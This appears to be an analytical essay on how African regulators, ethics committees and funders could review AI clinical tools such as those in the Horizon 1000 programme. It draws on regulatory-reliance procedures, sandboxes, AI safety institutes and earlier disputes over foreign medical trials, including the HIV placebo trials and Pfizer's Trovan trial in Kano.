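chance of a defect × yearly harm × years of use > (1 − chance of a defect) × yearly benefit × years of delay

Suppose a sound tool prevents five treatment failures per 1,000 patients a year and a defective one causes five. Without a review, clinics would use either tool for three years, and a review always finds the defect. A six-month review is worthwhile if the chance of a defect is above about 14%. If the review takes two months, the threshold falls to about 5%.

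These percentages are only illustrations, because real reviewers miss some defects and clinics notice others by themselves. But they show that faster review is worth having even for tools that are probably safe. If Gates is right about the urgency, it is a good reason to pay for faster local review.

### Is local review too slow or too weak?

The shortage of expertise is real. The Tony Blair Institute's *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation* (2025) describes regulators who have too few specialists, lose trained staff to other countries and struggle to enforce existing rules. It reports that by March 2024, seven African countries had drafted national AI strategies and none had comprehensive AI regulation.

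Those counts are old, and they measure AI laws rather than the ability to review medical software. Rwanda has since issued guidelines for such software, and Kenya's regulator has at least drafted some. There is little evidence on how long African ethics committees take to review AI studies. A change in the rules could bring AI Consult under the authority of Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board without any new experts.

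The Tony Blair Institute also draws a different conclusion from the shortages. It says governments cannot copy AI rules unchanged from one jurisdiction to another, because risks differ from place to place and countries that make the technology have different interests from those that buy it. A developer's terms of use are an extreme case of such copying because they are nearly identical everywhere.

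*AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) argues that local safety work speeds up adoption because people use technology they trust. Its best example is M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile money service, whose institutional backing and security reassured its first users. The paper contrasts M-PESA with the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost over $2 billion and never operated, and attributes the plant's failure to neglect of local risks.

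The Bataan nuclear plant is a poor comparison, since corruption allegations, the fall of President Marcos and the Chernobyl accident also helped to keep it shut. M-PESA is more instructive, though it partly supports Gates. Kenya's central bank let the service start in 2007 by stating that it had no objection, and detailed payment regulations followed only in 2014. So a country's own regulator can make an early decision even when it has few formal rules.

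### Can the developer test better?

A developer can almost certainly test its models for weapons knowledge and hacking ability. To test a clinic tool in Rwanda, the tester also has to know Kinyarwanda, the national guidelines and what the pharmacy stocks. Rwanda plans to try the Horizon 1000 tools in more than 50 clinics, according to the Associated Press' *Rwanda to test AI-powered technology in clinics* (2026). Audace Niyonkuru, who runs the Rwandan AI company Digital Umuganda, told the agency that tools without Kinyarwanda "would pose a serious barrier to effective care".

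A developer can partly make up for its ignorance of local conditions by hiring Rwandan clinicians and translators, much as OpenAI included Kenyan physicians among the graders in Penda's study.

The developer's conflict of interest is harder to fix. Suppose a test finds that the tool gives a wrong dose in 1% of visits in Kinyarwanda. A company that wants to launch may reasonably note that clinicians make more mistakes than that without the tool, while a health ministry may decide that 1% is too many for infants. Both have read the data correctly but disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and the company earns money if the tool launches. The company also decides which tests to run and which results to publish.

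A more basic problem with relying on the developer's rules is that they do not include the review they would replace. OpenAI's service terms disclaim medical use and leave compliance with medical law to the customer. The developer may well be the better tester, but it has not promised to test the tool on Rwandan patients, so if Rwanda's regulator stood aside, nobody outside the project would do so.

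### Would local bodies ever catch up?

Regulators learn to review AI tools by reviewing them. If the Rwanda FDA puts no AI tool through its own process for five years, its staff will know about as little about AI at the end as at the start, while the products become more complicated. Orembo warns that countries unable to evaluate imported systems stay dependent on evidence from elsewhere, and that deployment risks are under-measured as a result.

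The temporary arrangement could easily become permanent, because it lets the developer avoid a local review and the ministry avoid hiring reviewers. An exemption therefore needs an expiry date. The regulator could, for example, permit a tool in the first 50 clinics for 12 months, have Rwandan physicians grade a sample of its advice every three months, and let the permission lapse unless the regulator renews it. Patients would get the tool early, and the regulator would gain experience from a real case.

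A country can catch up without doing everything itself. A small country does not need its own team to test AI for bioweapons risks. Even rich countries rely on each other's medical reviews, and regulators have a well-established procedure for doing so.

### How regulatory reliance works

WHO (2021) has published guidance on reliance for medicines, vaccines and medical devices. In outline, a regulator that wants to rely on a foreign approval would work as follows:

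1. It checks that its law allows reliance, or at least does not forbid it, and publishes a list of the foreign authorities it trusts and its criteria for choosing them.
2. The manufacturer confirms that the product is essentially the same as the one the foreign authority assessed. It supplies the same documents, plus anything it has learned since.
3. The regulator obtains the foreign assessment. If the report is not public, the manufacturer may be able to supply it, or the two regulators can sign a confidentiality agreement.
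4. The regulator asks whether the findings hold in its own country, where patients may have different illnesses or take other medicines. If a difference could change the balance of benefit and risk, the manufacturer has to provide evidence.
5. The regulator does whatever further review it needs, then makes its own decision.
6. It monitors the product afterwards, including any changes the manufacturer makes.

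WHO describes four levels of reliance, each requiring more work from the relying regulator than the one before. The last column shows how each level applies to a clinic tool that Kenya has approved and Rwanda is considering.

| Level | What the regulator does | Kenyan clinic tool in Rwanda |
|---|---|---|
| Check of sameness | Confirms that this is the product the other authority assessed | Compare the model version, instructions and intended use |
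| Check of applicability | Confirms that the findings hold locally | Look at language, guidelines and the share of malaria cases |
| Abridged assessment | Reviews part of the evidence, using the foreign report | Have Rwandan physicians grade a sample of advice |
| Joint assessment | Reviews the product together with other authorities | Divide the file between Kigali and Nairobi |

#### When is an AI tool the same product?

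The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026) gives examples of how countries rely on other regulators' approvals. Singapore shortens its review of devices that an authority on its list has approved, provided the intended use is essentially unchanged. Brazil requires the device to be "essentially identical" to the approved one, including its technical specifications and safety study results.

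Unlike a pacemaker, a clinic tool built on a language model could rarely meet Brazil's standard. Moving AI Consult to Rwanda would require new instructions for Rwandan guidelines and probably a translation step, and the developer might replace the model a few months later. Under a strict reading of the standard, each of these changes would end reliance on a foreign assessment. A practical solution would be to accept a foreign assessment of the model's general medical knowledge until the model version changes, and to review the translation and instructions locally.

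The other obstacle is that there may be no foreign assessment to rely on. IMDRF describes a hypothetical regulator that decides not to rely on its neighbour for low-risk devices because the neighbour exempts them from registration and so has never assessed them. Rwanda would be in that position with AI Consult, since Kenya's Board did not review it.

#### Why a company's test report is not enough

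A developer might offer its own test results to make up for weak local capacity. It could argue that a thorough report on its model counts as "any other authoritative information", a phrase included in WHO's definition of reliance. But WHO describes the reference authority, the body being relied on, as a regulator or a trusted institution. The manufacturer's role is to confirm that the product is the same as the one the authority assessed and to supply documents.

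This division is reasonable because a regulator can demand data that the company left out and can refuse the product. It also has no sales to lose, and the government or the courts can hold it accountable for mistakes. A company's report is evidence for a regulator to examine. If the Rwanda FDA accepted the report as an assessment, no independent body in any country would have examined the tool. An independent laboratory that the developer pays, but that can publish a failure, would come closer to providing an independent assessment.

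IMDRF adds that no outside authority or institution should force a regulator to rely on another regulator's decisions, and that the regulator should be free to stop doing so. In its health funding agreement with the United States, Kenya promised to use FDA authorisations, which comes at least uncomfortably close to imposed reliance.

Reliance has worked on a modest scale. According to a WHO update on medical devices, 41 national authorities had joined WHO's collaborative procedure for diagnostic tests by November 2025 and had registered 38 products through it, in 71 days on average. Reviews of AI tools would probably take longer because, unlike tests on samples such as blood, the tools can change from month to month.

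### Ways to share the work

Reliance works only if somebody has already done a review. Where nobody has, the host country and its partners have to divide the work themselves. Five arrangements could help, though most have achieved little so far for clinic tools.

#### Joint ethics review

If a foreign ethics committee and a host-country committee review a plan one after the other, taking three months each, the team may wait more than six months when the second committee asks for changes that the first must approve. In a joint review, both committees would receive the plan on the same day, combine their questions into one list, meet to discuss the answers, and then decide separately. The host committee would keep its veto. It could also learn how the foreign committee examines a model's error rates, and the foreign committee would learn what consent means in a Rwandan health centre.

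Medicines regulators in Africa already share the work of assessment. Countries in southern Africa assess medicines together under the ZAZIBONA procedure, and each then makes its own decision on the joint recommendation. The procedure began with Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia. The African Vaccine Regulatory Forum, which WHO set up in 2006, has brought regulators and ethics committees together to review vaccine trials, including trials of Ebola vaccines.

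There seems to be no comparable record for AI tools. Joint ethics review would also not cover a tool that clinics use outside a study.

#### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a new product on a limited scale while the regulator supervises it and sometimes relaxes its usual rules. This is attractive where local capacity is weak, because patients get early access and the regulator gets practice.

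The Communications Authority of Kenya has run an ICT sandbox since 2023. The Datasphere Initiative's *Kenya's ICT Sandbox* calls it the first in Africa outside the financial sector but describes it as "nascent". It reports that the Authority had received three applications, accepted one and was considering the other two. Tests last 6 to 12 months. Applicants need a company incorporated in Kenya or a licence from an equivalent foreign communications regulator, according to the Authority's *Eligibility Requirements*.

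The Communications Authority of Kenya's sandbox would not suit AI Consult, because the Authority knows about networks and has no reason to know whether advice on meningitis is sound. Its *CA Regulatory Sandbox* lists fields such as broadcasting, cybersecurity, telecommunications and e-commerce, but not health. Dawan Africa's *CA opens regulatory sandbox for tech innovators* reported that a 2026 call for applications invited AI, but only for uses in information and communications.

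In April, a meeting in Nairobi proposed a separate 90-day sandbox for AI (Kamau, 2026, *Kenya urged to pilot AI regulatory Sandbox*). Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, said it would help the government avoid stifling a young industry. Ninety days is short for testing a clinic tool. Penda's trial enrolled patients for 12 weeks and followed each for 14 days, so it would have overrun by about a week even before data analysis. For health tools, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board would have to run the sandbox or share in running it, and the board could use the first weeks for shadow mode.

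#### Agreements with AI safety institutes

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models. Several have agreements with developers to examine models before public release. According to Orembo, this access is voluntary and the testing focuses mainly on model risks, not deployment risks. She adds that few countries in the Global South take part in the institutes' network, and that those outside it lose the chance to test foreign systems themselves.

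Kenya is an exception. It was a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, and the only African one (KBC, *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*). The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members later renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK government announced that Britain would coordinate it. The new name fits the work fairly well, since the network mainly produces testing methods.

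One of these products is directly useful to Kenya. Kenya took part in a joint exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, on how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Such an exercise can show whether a model refuses harmful requests as reliably in Swahili as in English.

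The members have also agreed on practices for automated evaluations, in which software runs and scores the tests. NIST, the American standards agency, published these with a list of open questions in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document published in July 2026, presents shared evaluation methods as a way to build trust across borders. A Kenyan tester could use such methods on a clinic tool, but neither publication approves or rejects any product, and membership in the network does not by itself give Kenya access to unreleased models.

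Kenya has also gone directly to a developer. Whitehead (2026), in *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*, reports that the country signed a joint declaration with Anthropic in September, days after the company named Kenya in a report on threats. The announcement included no funding, tools or timetable. According to KBC's *Kenya, Anthropic advance responsible AI collaboration*, the agreement covers safety, evaluation and health care, and includes promises to test applications in line with Kenyan law and to strengthen Kenya's own capacity to evaluate AI.

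Kenya's declaration with Anthropic goes further on evaluation than the public accounts of the company's memorandum with Rwanda. Thigo led talks with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, before the signing, and KBC's *Kenya targets frontier tech firms in direct partnerships for national AI strategy* lists independent evaluation among the priorities. Details still to come will determine whether the declaration provides for that independence. Kenya could ask for early notice of new model versions, test access for a Kenyan laboratory, and the right to publish what the laboratory finds. If Anthropic trained the evaluators and chose the tests, Kenya would have more skilled staff but no independent check.

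#### A pooled African institute

Orembo thinks it is unrealistic to build a sophisticated evaluation body in each of Africa's 54 countries. She proposes a regional safety institute under the African Union that would pool scarce experts and build on the union's existing data and AI strategies. It would also include civil society groups, which often hear of harm before it appears in official reports.

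Sharing a regional institute could greatly reduce the number of specialists needed. If a useful team needs ten specialists, 54 national teams would need 540, while a regional institute with 60 could offer more depth in each subject. Countries could also share test sets where languages cross borders. Kenya and Tanzania could use the same Swahili set, and one in Kinyarwanda would need only moderate changes for Kirundi, spoken in Burundi. Each country would still have to check its own guidelines and clinics, but it could begin from a report that African clinicians helped to write.

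The institute is still only a proposal. Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reported in September that Kenya would lead on AI safety in Africa, and that discussions had gained momentum since President William Ruto met President Emmanuel Macron of France at a summit in Nairobi. Omelo's *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* reports that Eswatini has opened an AI standards centre that aims to reduce dependence on external assessments. If several governments start their own centres, they may compete for the same few experts.

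A continental body can take years to set up. The African Medicines Agency's treaty dates from 2019 and came into force in 2021, but the agency appointed its first director general only in 2025. Because the agency already has a mandate for medical products, adding a unit for clinical software might be quicker than negotiating a new institute. That unit would not cover credit scoring or welfare systems, which Orembo also worries about.

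#### Paying for review from grants

Several of these arrangements need money more than new law, and the programmes that bring in the tools could provide it. The independent audit of AI Consult covered 1,469 visits. If two physicians each spent ten minutes grading every visit and earned $30 an hour, the grading would cost about $15,000. The Kenyan Board's highest registration fee, $2,500 for five years, would cover a sixth of that. One per cent of Horizon 1000's budget would pay for the grading for more than 30 such audits.

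Neither of the Gates Foundation's two programmes has publicly set aside money for host regulators or ethics committees. EVAH pays for evaluation, but teams must prepare their ethics application before any money arrives, so a small advance towards that work would make it easier for clinic chains to apply. WHO warns that a regulator adopting reliance needs a sustainable source of funds to protect its finances and expertise.

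A regulator that depends on a foundation's money to review AI tools may hesitate to reject one that the foundation supports. Funders could reduce this risk by paying a fixed amount, owed whether or not the tool is approved, into a common fund before the review starts. The regulator should choose the reviewers, because a funder that picked them would bring back the conflict of interest that makes a developer's own tests insufficient.

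## When does an outside ethics standard become an imposition?

Critics may accuse a sponsor (whoever runs or pays for a study from abroad) of imposition for opposite reasons. If it skips ethics review, they may say it is imposing a risk. This complaint is about a *double standard*, in which outsiders do something in a poor country that they would not accept at home. If the sponsor insists on review, critics may say it is imposing its values. They call this *ethical imperialism*, in which outsiders force their own standard on people who would choose a different one. A sponsor can easily provoke one complaint by answering the other. For example, if it applies its home rules everywhere to avoid a double standard, local people have less left to decide.

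Medical researchers argued about both complaints long before clinics used language models, and two of their worst disputes began with trials in the 1990s.

### The placebo trials of HIV drugs

In 1994, a trial in the United States and France found that the drug AZT cut the share of babies who caught HIV from their mothers from about 25% to 8%. Women started the drug as early as the 14th week of pregnancy and received it through a drip during labour, and their newborns took it too. Most clinics in Africa and Thailand could not provide this treatment, because women often came for care only late in pregnancy and the full course cost more than their governments could pay. Researchers therefore planned trials of a shorter, cheaper course of tablets, and most of these trials gave the comparison group a placebo.

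Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe of Public Citizen, an American consumer group, criticized the trials in the New England Journal of Medicine in September 1997. In 15 of the 16 trials they counted in developing countries, some or all of the women received no HIV drug. The US government paid for nine of the 15. Lurie and Wolfe wanted researchers to compare the short course of AZT with the proven course, so that every woman would get the drug.

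Marcia Angell, the journal's executive editor, agreed with them in *The Ethics of Clinical Research in the Third World*. She started from the rule that researchers may assign treatments at random only if they have no good reason to think one is better. After 1994 they had a very good reason to think AZT was better than nothing. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on people, the comparison group was also entitled to the "best proven" treatment, which Angell took to mean the best anywhere. She warned that letting researchers offer only the local standard would allow them to run studies on poor people that they could not run in the sponsor's own country.

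She compared the trials with the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service followed 412 poor African-American men with untreated syphilis from 1932 to 1972, continuing even after penicillin became widely available. The study's defenders had said that the men would probably not have been treated anyway, and that the findings would be especially valuable to people like them. Defenders of the HIV trials were saying much the same about women in Africa and Thailand.

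Harold Varmus and David Satcher, who led the two American agencies sponsoring the trials, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), replied two weeks later. In *Ethical complexities of conducting research in developing countries* (1997), they called the Tuskegee comparison unfair. Nobody had shown that the full course worked in developing countries, they argued, and a placebo trial would give a definite answer about the short one. The US National Bioethics Advisory Commission (NBAC), which advised the president, later collected the defenders' arguments in *Ethical Issues in International Research*:

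1. Women in these countries ordinarily received no treatment, so the trials left them no worse off.
2. A placebo trial needs fewer participants and finishes much sooner.
3. The full course would stay unaffordable, so a comparison with it would tell these countries very little.
4. If the short course worked, governments could offer it to all pregnant women with HIV.

The claim that the women were no worse off is the weakest, because it would justify withholding almost any treatment from someone poor enough. The claim about speed has better support. The CDC compared the short course with a placebo in about 400 women in Bangkok and reported in early 1998 that the drug had halved transmission, with 18 babies infected in the treated group and 37 in the placebo group. Marc Lallemant led another trial in Thailand that gave AZT to every woman and compared courses of different lengths. Angell notes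 that the NIH had pressed him to include a placebo group. His team enrolled more than 1,400 women and published the results in 2000. Researchers could therefore do without a placebo in the same country, but they needed a larger study and about two more years.

By estimates of the period, more than 1,000 babies a day caught HIV from their mothers, so two years was a long time to wait for an answer. But a quick answer could save babies only where someone paid for the drug. Thailand made AZT part of its national programme around 2000, while across low- and middle-income countries only about 10% of pregnant women with HIV received drugs to protect their babies in 2004. The case for speed was therefore strongest in Thailand, which was also one of the countries best able to afford a longer course.

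Some host-country researchers resented the criticism. Edward Mbidde, who chaired the AIDS research committee of the Uganda Cancer Institute, wrote to the NIH that these were Ugandan studies, conducted by Ugandans on their own people and for their good. He said Uganda had taken American money because it lacked its own. In his view, the imposition came from the Americans trying to stop the trials.

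Angell's editorial discusses a placebo trial of tuberculosis prevention among Ugandans with HIV. A Ugandan government body and an American university board had both approved the trial, and the participants had consented. The journal published the results after long deliberation, but Angell kept some of her misgivings, because she thinks general codes are less vulnerable to the pressures that can sway people approving a particular study. She knew this view could be called imperialism, since she had titled a 1988 editorial *Ethical imperialism?* Her position is consistent, but it means that a Ugandan approval carries little weight with an editor in Boston who disagrees with it.

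The codes later became more favourable to sponsors. In 2002 the World Medical Association added a note to the Declaration of Helsinki allowing trials to use placebos, even where a proven treatment exists, if there are compelling scientific reasons. In 2008 the American FDA stopped using the declaration as its standard for foreign drug trials.

### Pfizer's trial in Kano

In 1996, during a meningitis epidemic, Pfizer ran a two-week trial of a new antibiotic, Trovan, at a hospital in Kano, northern Nigeria. Its researchers gave Trovan to about 100 children and an established drug to about 100 others. Eleven of the children died, five on Trovan and six on the other drug, and others were deaf or lame afterwards. Meningitis itself can cause death, deafness and lameness. SOMO, a Dutch group that monitors companies, accepts in its critical article *Pfizer should make ethics a priority* that nobody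 has proved a direct link between the trial and the children's deaths or injuries.

The stronger complaint is about permission. A Nigerian government panel found no records that Pfizer had told the children or their parents they were in an experiment, according to a Washington Post report relayed in CNNMoney's *Paper* (2006). Pfizer says it obtained spoken consent through a local nurse. The Post also reported that Pfizer told American patients in a later trial that similar drugs had damaged joints in animals, but did not tell the Nigerian patients, which, if true, is a clear double standard.

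Pfizer defended the trial with a letter of approval from the hospital's ethics committee, dated 28 March 1996, a week before the trial began. Abdulhamid Isa Dutse, the Nigerian doctor who ran the trial locally, admitted to the panel that he had written the letter after the experiment and backdated it, according to Deseret News' *Panel faults Pfizer in 1996 Nigerian drug trial*. The hospital's medical director said it had no ethics committee at the time. Pfizer later conceded that the letter was written after the trial began, VOA reported, but it has always denied wrongdoing. The company says it acted with the Nigerian government's full knowledge and in line with Nigerian law, in a statement reproduced in Pharma Manufacturing's *Pfizer responds to Washington Post article on Trovan trials in Nigeria*.

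Even if this is true, it does not replace a review. Officials can know about a trial without having examined its plan or consent procedure, and nobody independent had a chance to stop this one. Doctors Without Borders staff working in another part of the hospital took their concerns to both Pfizer and the local authorities, but the trial continued, according to the organization's *Pfizer Falsely Claims MSF Involvement in the Company's Unethical 1996 Drug Trials*.

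The US FDA required companies to show that an ethics committee had reviewed a foreign trial in advance, so Pfizer sent it the letter. This rule should have caught the problem, but an official in Maryland who had the letter would still have had to contact Kano to learn that the committee did not exist.

The panel recommended that Pfizer face sanctions, apologise and pay restitution, and that Nigeria reform its own rules. In 2009 Pfizer settled with Kano state for $75 million. The trial had probably damaged other health programmes too. In 2003 Kano suspended polio vaccination for about 11 months amid rumours that the vaccine harmed children, and researchers have blamed part of the distrust on the Trovan trial.

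### The American assurance

The US government's rules for research on people, known as the Common Rule, apply to research it funds in any country. An institution in Kampala or Boston that takes part in research for the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) must first file an *assurance*, a written promise to follow the rules. HHS requires a senior official to sign it, the institution to renew it every five years, and the committees that review the research to register with the department's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP). Each committee needs at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution.

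Researchers complained about repeated assurance requirements to the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission, which reported in 2001. Under the system then ending, each source of funds needed its own assurance, so a single study could require several, and a change of funder meant another. One researcher called it "stupid and embarrassing" to make a foreign partner's committee seek approval each time. Another said the foreign partners had almost pulled out.

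NBAC also commissioned a survey of more than 500 researchers. Among those from developing countries, 92% thought American regulations should not dictate who sits on a host country's ethics committee, as did 83% of the Americans. But 85% of the developing-country researchers wanted local review for every study, compared with 77% of the Americans. They objected mostly to American procedure, and they valued review itself at least as much as the Americans did.

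In 29% of the studies that American researchers described, the host country's ethics committee existed because of US rules. Public Citizen, which had attacked the HIV trials, defended mandatory American review when NBAC proposed to relax it. It cited a researcher's account of Morocco, which had no review board because the health ministry saw no need for one. A letter from a division director served as approval. Requiring a committee there would have overridden the ministry but given patients a protection their government had not offered.

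One provision of the Common Rule could satisfy both sides. It lets the head of a US agency accept a foreign institution's procedures if they protect people at least as well as the American ones. HHS's *Report of the Equivalent Protections Working Group* (2003) explains how this might work. Officials would first identify what each American procedure is meant to protect, then check whether the foreign procedure protects it too. For example, in a country where people find it frightening to sign official documents, an institution could let its committee decide when a signature was appropriate, as long as it had other ways to make sure that people understood the study and joined freely.

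Between 1991, when the US government finalised the Common Rule, and 2005, no agency published a formal finding that foreign protections for research subjects were equivalent, according to OHRP's *Protection of Human Subjects, Proposed Criteria for Determinations of Equivalent Protection* (2005). Foreign institutions could name another standard on their assurance, such as Canada's research ethics policy, but without such a finding they still had to meet every American requirement in research for the Department of Health and Human Services.

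In March 2026 OHRP revised the assurance and stopped asking foreign institutions to name a standard, citing simplification. Under OHRP's *Terms of the Federalwide Assurance for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2025), the version it submitted for the revision, foreign institutions follow the Common Rule unless an agency head accepts their procedures as equivalent. The change saves them some paperwork and reflects more accurately how little choice they had, but it doesn't make a finding of equivalence more likely.

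The assurance covers only research that the US government supports or conducts. It would not have applied to Pfizer's privately run trial, and it would not apply to a study that the Gates Foundation and OpenAI ran with their own money.

### What a sponsor owes the host country

Research ethics has produced three main responses to these disputes, and they make different demands on a sponsor.

Under *host-country review*, the sponsor must submit its plan to an independent committee in the host country, wait for the decision and accept a refusal. NBAC found that committees in developing countries were less likely than American ones to raise problems with a study. The researchers it surveyed also saw a conflict of interest, since studies bring "desperately needed resources" to the governments and institutions that approve them. After Kano, a careful sponsor should also confirm that the committee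 exists and met. It can pay to train the members but should have no part in choosing them.

Under the principle of *local need*, a sponsor must study a problem that matters to the people taking part, and should plan before the trial begins how the community will benefit if the treatment works. NBAC did not think a sponsor had an absolute duty to supply a successful treatment to a whole country, but it wanted sponsors to make serious efforts to provide it and favoured agreements in advance. For the HIV trials, such an agreement could have settled who would pay for the short course. Without one, the defenders who argued that governments could provide the drug were only hoping that they would.

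The *Global Code of Conduct for Research in Resource-Poor Settings* (2018) combines both ideas and adds to them. It came from TRUST, an EU-funded project whose members consulted San people in southern Africa and sex workers in Nairobi. It targets *ethics dumping*, the European Commission's term for moving research that would be unacceptable at home to places with weaker rules. The Commission now uses the Code as a reference for research it funds.

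Under the Code's 23 articles, sponsors and researchers must agree with local partners on a study's relevance, include local researchers from design to authorship, seek local ethics review even if they have approval at home, and report the findings back to participants. They should check in advance whether the project will draw nurses or laboratory staff away from local services. They must not put people's privacy at risk, even if the host country's data protection law is weak.

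The Code's most useful article says that researchers should not do in a poorer setting what a richer one would prohibit or severely restrict. Exceptions are possible for local reasons, such as a disease that richer countries do not have, but the researchers must agree them with local stakeholders and publish their justification. The HIV trials might have qualified, but their sponsors would have had to settle the argument over placebos with local partners before enrolling anyone, rather than in a journal afterwards. The Code has no penalties of its own, so a company that takes no European research money can ignore it.

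### The same complaints about AI

Critics of AI in global health have made both complaints. *The Role of Private Actors in Shaping AI Governance in Healthcare*, a student paper by Andrea Rodriguez from Carleton University in Canada, summarises several of them. Shaffer and colleagues (2023) accuse the Gates Foundation of favouring narrow technical fixes over stronger health systems, and object to careless deployment of AI where there is almost no democratic control. This criticism is close to the complaint about a double standard. Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist, comes closer to the charge of imperialism, arguing that tools built on Western data and values suit African conditions badly and can displace local inventions.

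Rodriguez argues that partnerships reflect outside priorities more than domestic ones because firms and donors control the money, infrastructure, expertise and data that governments need. She cites a 2024 report that attributes 66% of AI health projects in Sub-Saharan Africa to private actors. That figure may be unreliable, since the organisations she lists as private include Canada's International Development Research Centre, a public body. The more worrying finding is that governments are largely absent from the funding chain, so they have little say over whether projects fit national plans.

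Orembo's complaint that frontier safety tests miss local harms is also about priorities. Regulators in Kenya and Rwanda must work with evidence gathered to answer other people's questions, even though nobody has forced a rule on either country in this case.

Horizon 1000 gives some support to the worry about double standards. Bill Gates expects AI to spread faster in poorer countries' health care than in rich countries' because the need is greater and governments are keen, according to *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (Cullinan, 2026). Peter Sands of the Global Fund expects the same, partly because richer economies regulate more. Angell described the same incentive in 1997, writing that tighter rules at home made research abroad more attractive. Neither Gates nor Sands proposes avoiding regulation, though, and Rwanda already had guidelines for medical software.

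The programme does better on local need. Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's ICT minister, told the World Economic Forum that malaria makes up around 70% of the cases handled by the country's 60,000 community health workers. She said the government wants AI to help them diagnose it and to predict outbreaks, and she also wants better forecasts so that clinics do not run out of medicines. These are her government's priorities, and she said the government was also talking to Anthropic, which gave Rwanda an alternative to OpenAI. The partners plan to expand to Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria, where people in Kano may ask harder questions about consent.

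### Could the host country have refused, changed or left?

These cases suggest a test for imposition. Could the host country have refused the arrangement, changed it or left it, and what would each have cost? (Who may answer for the country is a separate problem, which the next section takes up.)

A country's loss from refusing a standard is better measured against what it already had than against everything it could have gained. Otherwise, a large grant would be a worse imposition than a small one, because a country forgoes more by declining it. A ministry that declines a new study keeps what it had, whereas one that rejects a new condition on a programme already treating its patients may lose care they depend on. A country therefore usually loses less by refusing at the beginning than by leaving later.

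| Arrangement | Refuse? | Change? | Leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV placebo trials | Yes, by withholding approval, at the cost of the trial | Sometimes: Lallemant's trial in Thailand had no placebo | Yes, though women already in the trial could lose their care |
| Trovan in Kano | No committee existed to refuse | No sign that anyone could | The authorities could have stopped the trial, but did not |
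| American assurance | Yes, at the cost of US research money | On paper, through a finding of equivalence | Yes, at the cost of current grants |

The test detects ethical imperialism better than it detects double standards. Uganda could have refused the placebo trials, so nobody forced them on it, but that does not answer Angell's objection. A woman whose only alternative to a placebo trial is no care may join freely, but the researcher may still be wrong to offer the trial. A sponsor therefore also has to answer the Code's question of whether its own country would allow the study and, if not, what local reason justifies it.

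The EVAH funders' rule that a team needs ethics approval before it signs the award agreement is a good case for the test. Suppose a Rwandan clinic chain wants to study a malaria tool. It can refuse the condition by declining the grant. It would go without the funding, but its clinicians could keep using the tool in ordinary care if the law allows. The chain cannot remove the approval requirement, but Rwanda requires ethics review of research on people anyway, and Rwanda's own committee decides what consent should look like. If the chain drops the study halfway, it loses the remaining money and the results, but no patient loses treatment. By this test, the condition is hardly an imposition.

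Small changes to the grant would alter that result. Suppose the funder also required approval from a committee in its own country, and that committee insisted on signed consent forms. If Rwanda's committee judged that signatures would scare patients away, it could not waive them without the project losing the grant. The funder could fix this by accepting other forms of consent that protect patients equally well. To keep that option from going unused, as the American one did, the funder could set a deadline for its decisions and give written reasons for any refusal.

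Suppose the same grant also paid for the clinics' malaria drugs. The chain could no longer give up the grant without endangering patients, so even a reasonable demand about consent forms would be hard to resist. As with the data terms in Kenya's health agreement with the United States, a separate contract for the research conditions would remove that pressure.

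## Who is entitled to set the rules?

Rwanda's health minister can sign an agreement for the whole country, including people who would have refused it. A clinic manager can accept a grant on behalf of nurses and patients, and a developer can change its terms for every customer at once. All of them have the power to make rules for others, and *legitimacy* concerns whether they also have the right.

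### What the right to rule consists of

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, ask when bodies that no electorate controls, such as the World Trade Organization, have the right to rule. They call an institution legitimate in the *sociological* sense if people widely believe it has that right, and in the *normative* sense if it actually does. If every clinic in Kigali followed OpenAI's terms without complaint, that would show only that people accept the terms, not that OpenAI has the right to set them.

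On this account, an institution with the right to rule is morally justified in making rules and penalizing violations. People subject to the rules also have a reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, whatever they think of each rule. For example, someone who agrees to a club's rules when joining has a reason to follow even the silly ones. Penda similarly has a reason to follow OpenAI's terms because it agreed to them, but its patients did not.

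The right to set rules can come from participation, because the people under the rules had a say in them, or from results, because the rules bring people benefits they would not otherwise get. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf called these input and output legitimacy. A rule can have one without the other. Foreign experts might write a dosing rule that saves children's lives without consulting any parents, or a town meeting might vote for a remedy that does nothing. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, holds that results can give international institutions some legitimacy even if they are neither democratic nor the product of a fair agreement.

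Buchanan and Keohane propose what they call the Complex Standard of legitimacy, after rejecting three simpler ones. Consent by all states is not enough, because many governments violate their own citizens' rights and so have no legitimacy to pass on. Consent by democratic states is better, but a weak state has little choice but to join the WTO, so its consent is barely voluntary. Global democracy would need a worldwide public and institutions that do not exist.

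| Part of the standard | What it requires | What one would ask about a clinic programme |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic consent | Democratic states continue to agree | Can a government that answers to voters withdraw? |
| Minimal moral acceptability | No persistent violation of basic human rights | Do the rules expose patients to serious abuse? |
| Comparative benefit | Better results than a feasible alternative | Would patients do worse under local rules alone? |
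| Institutional integrity | Conduct that matches declared goals and procedures | Do the tools follow national guidelines, as the partners promised? |
| Openness to challenge | Outsiders get the information to judge the institution and can dispute whom it answers to | Can a patients' group see the test results and object to who graded them? |

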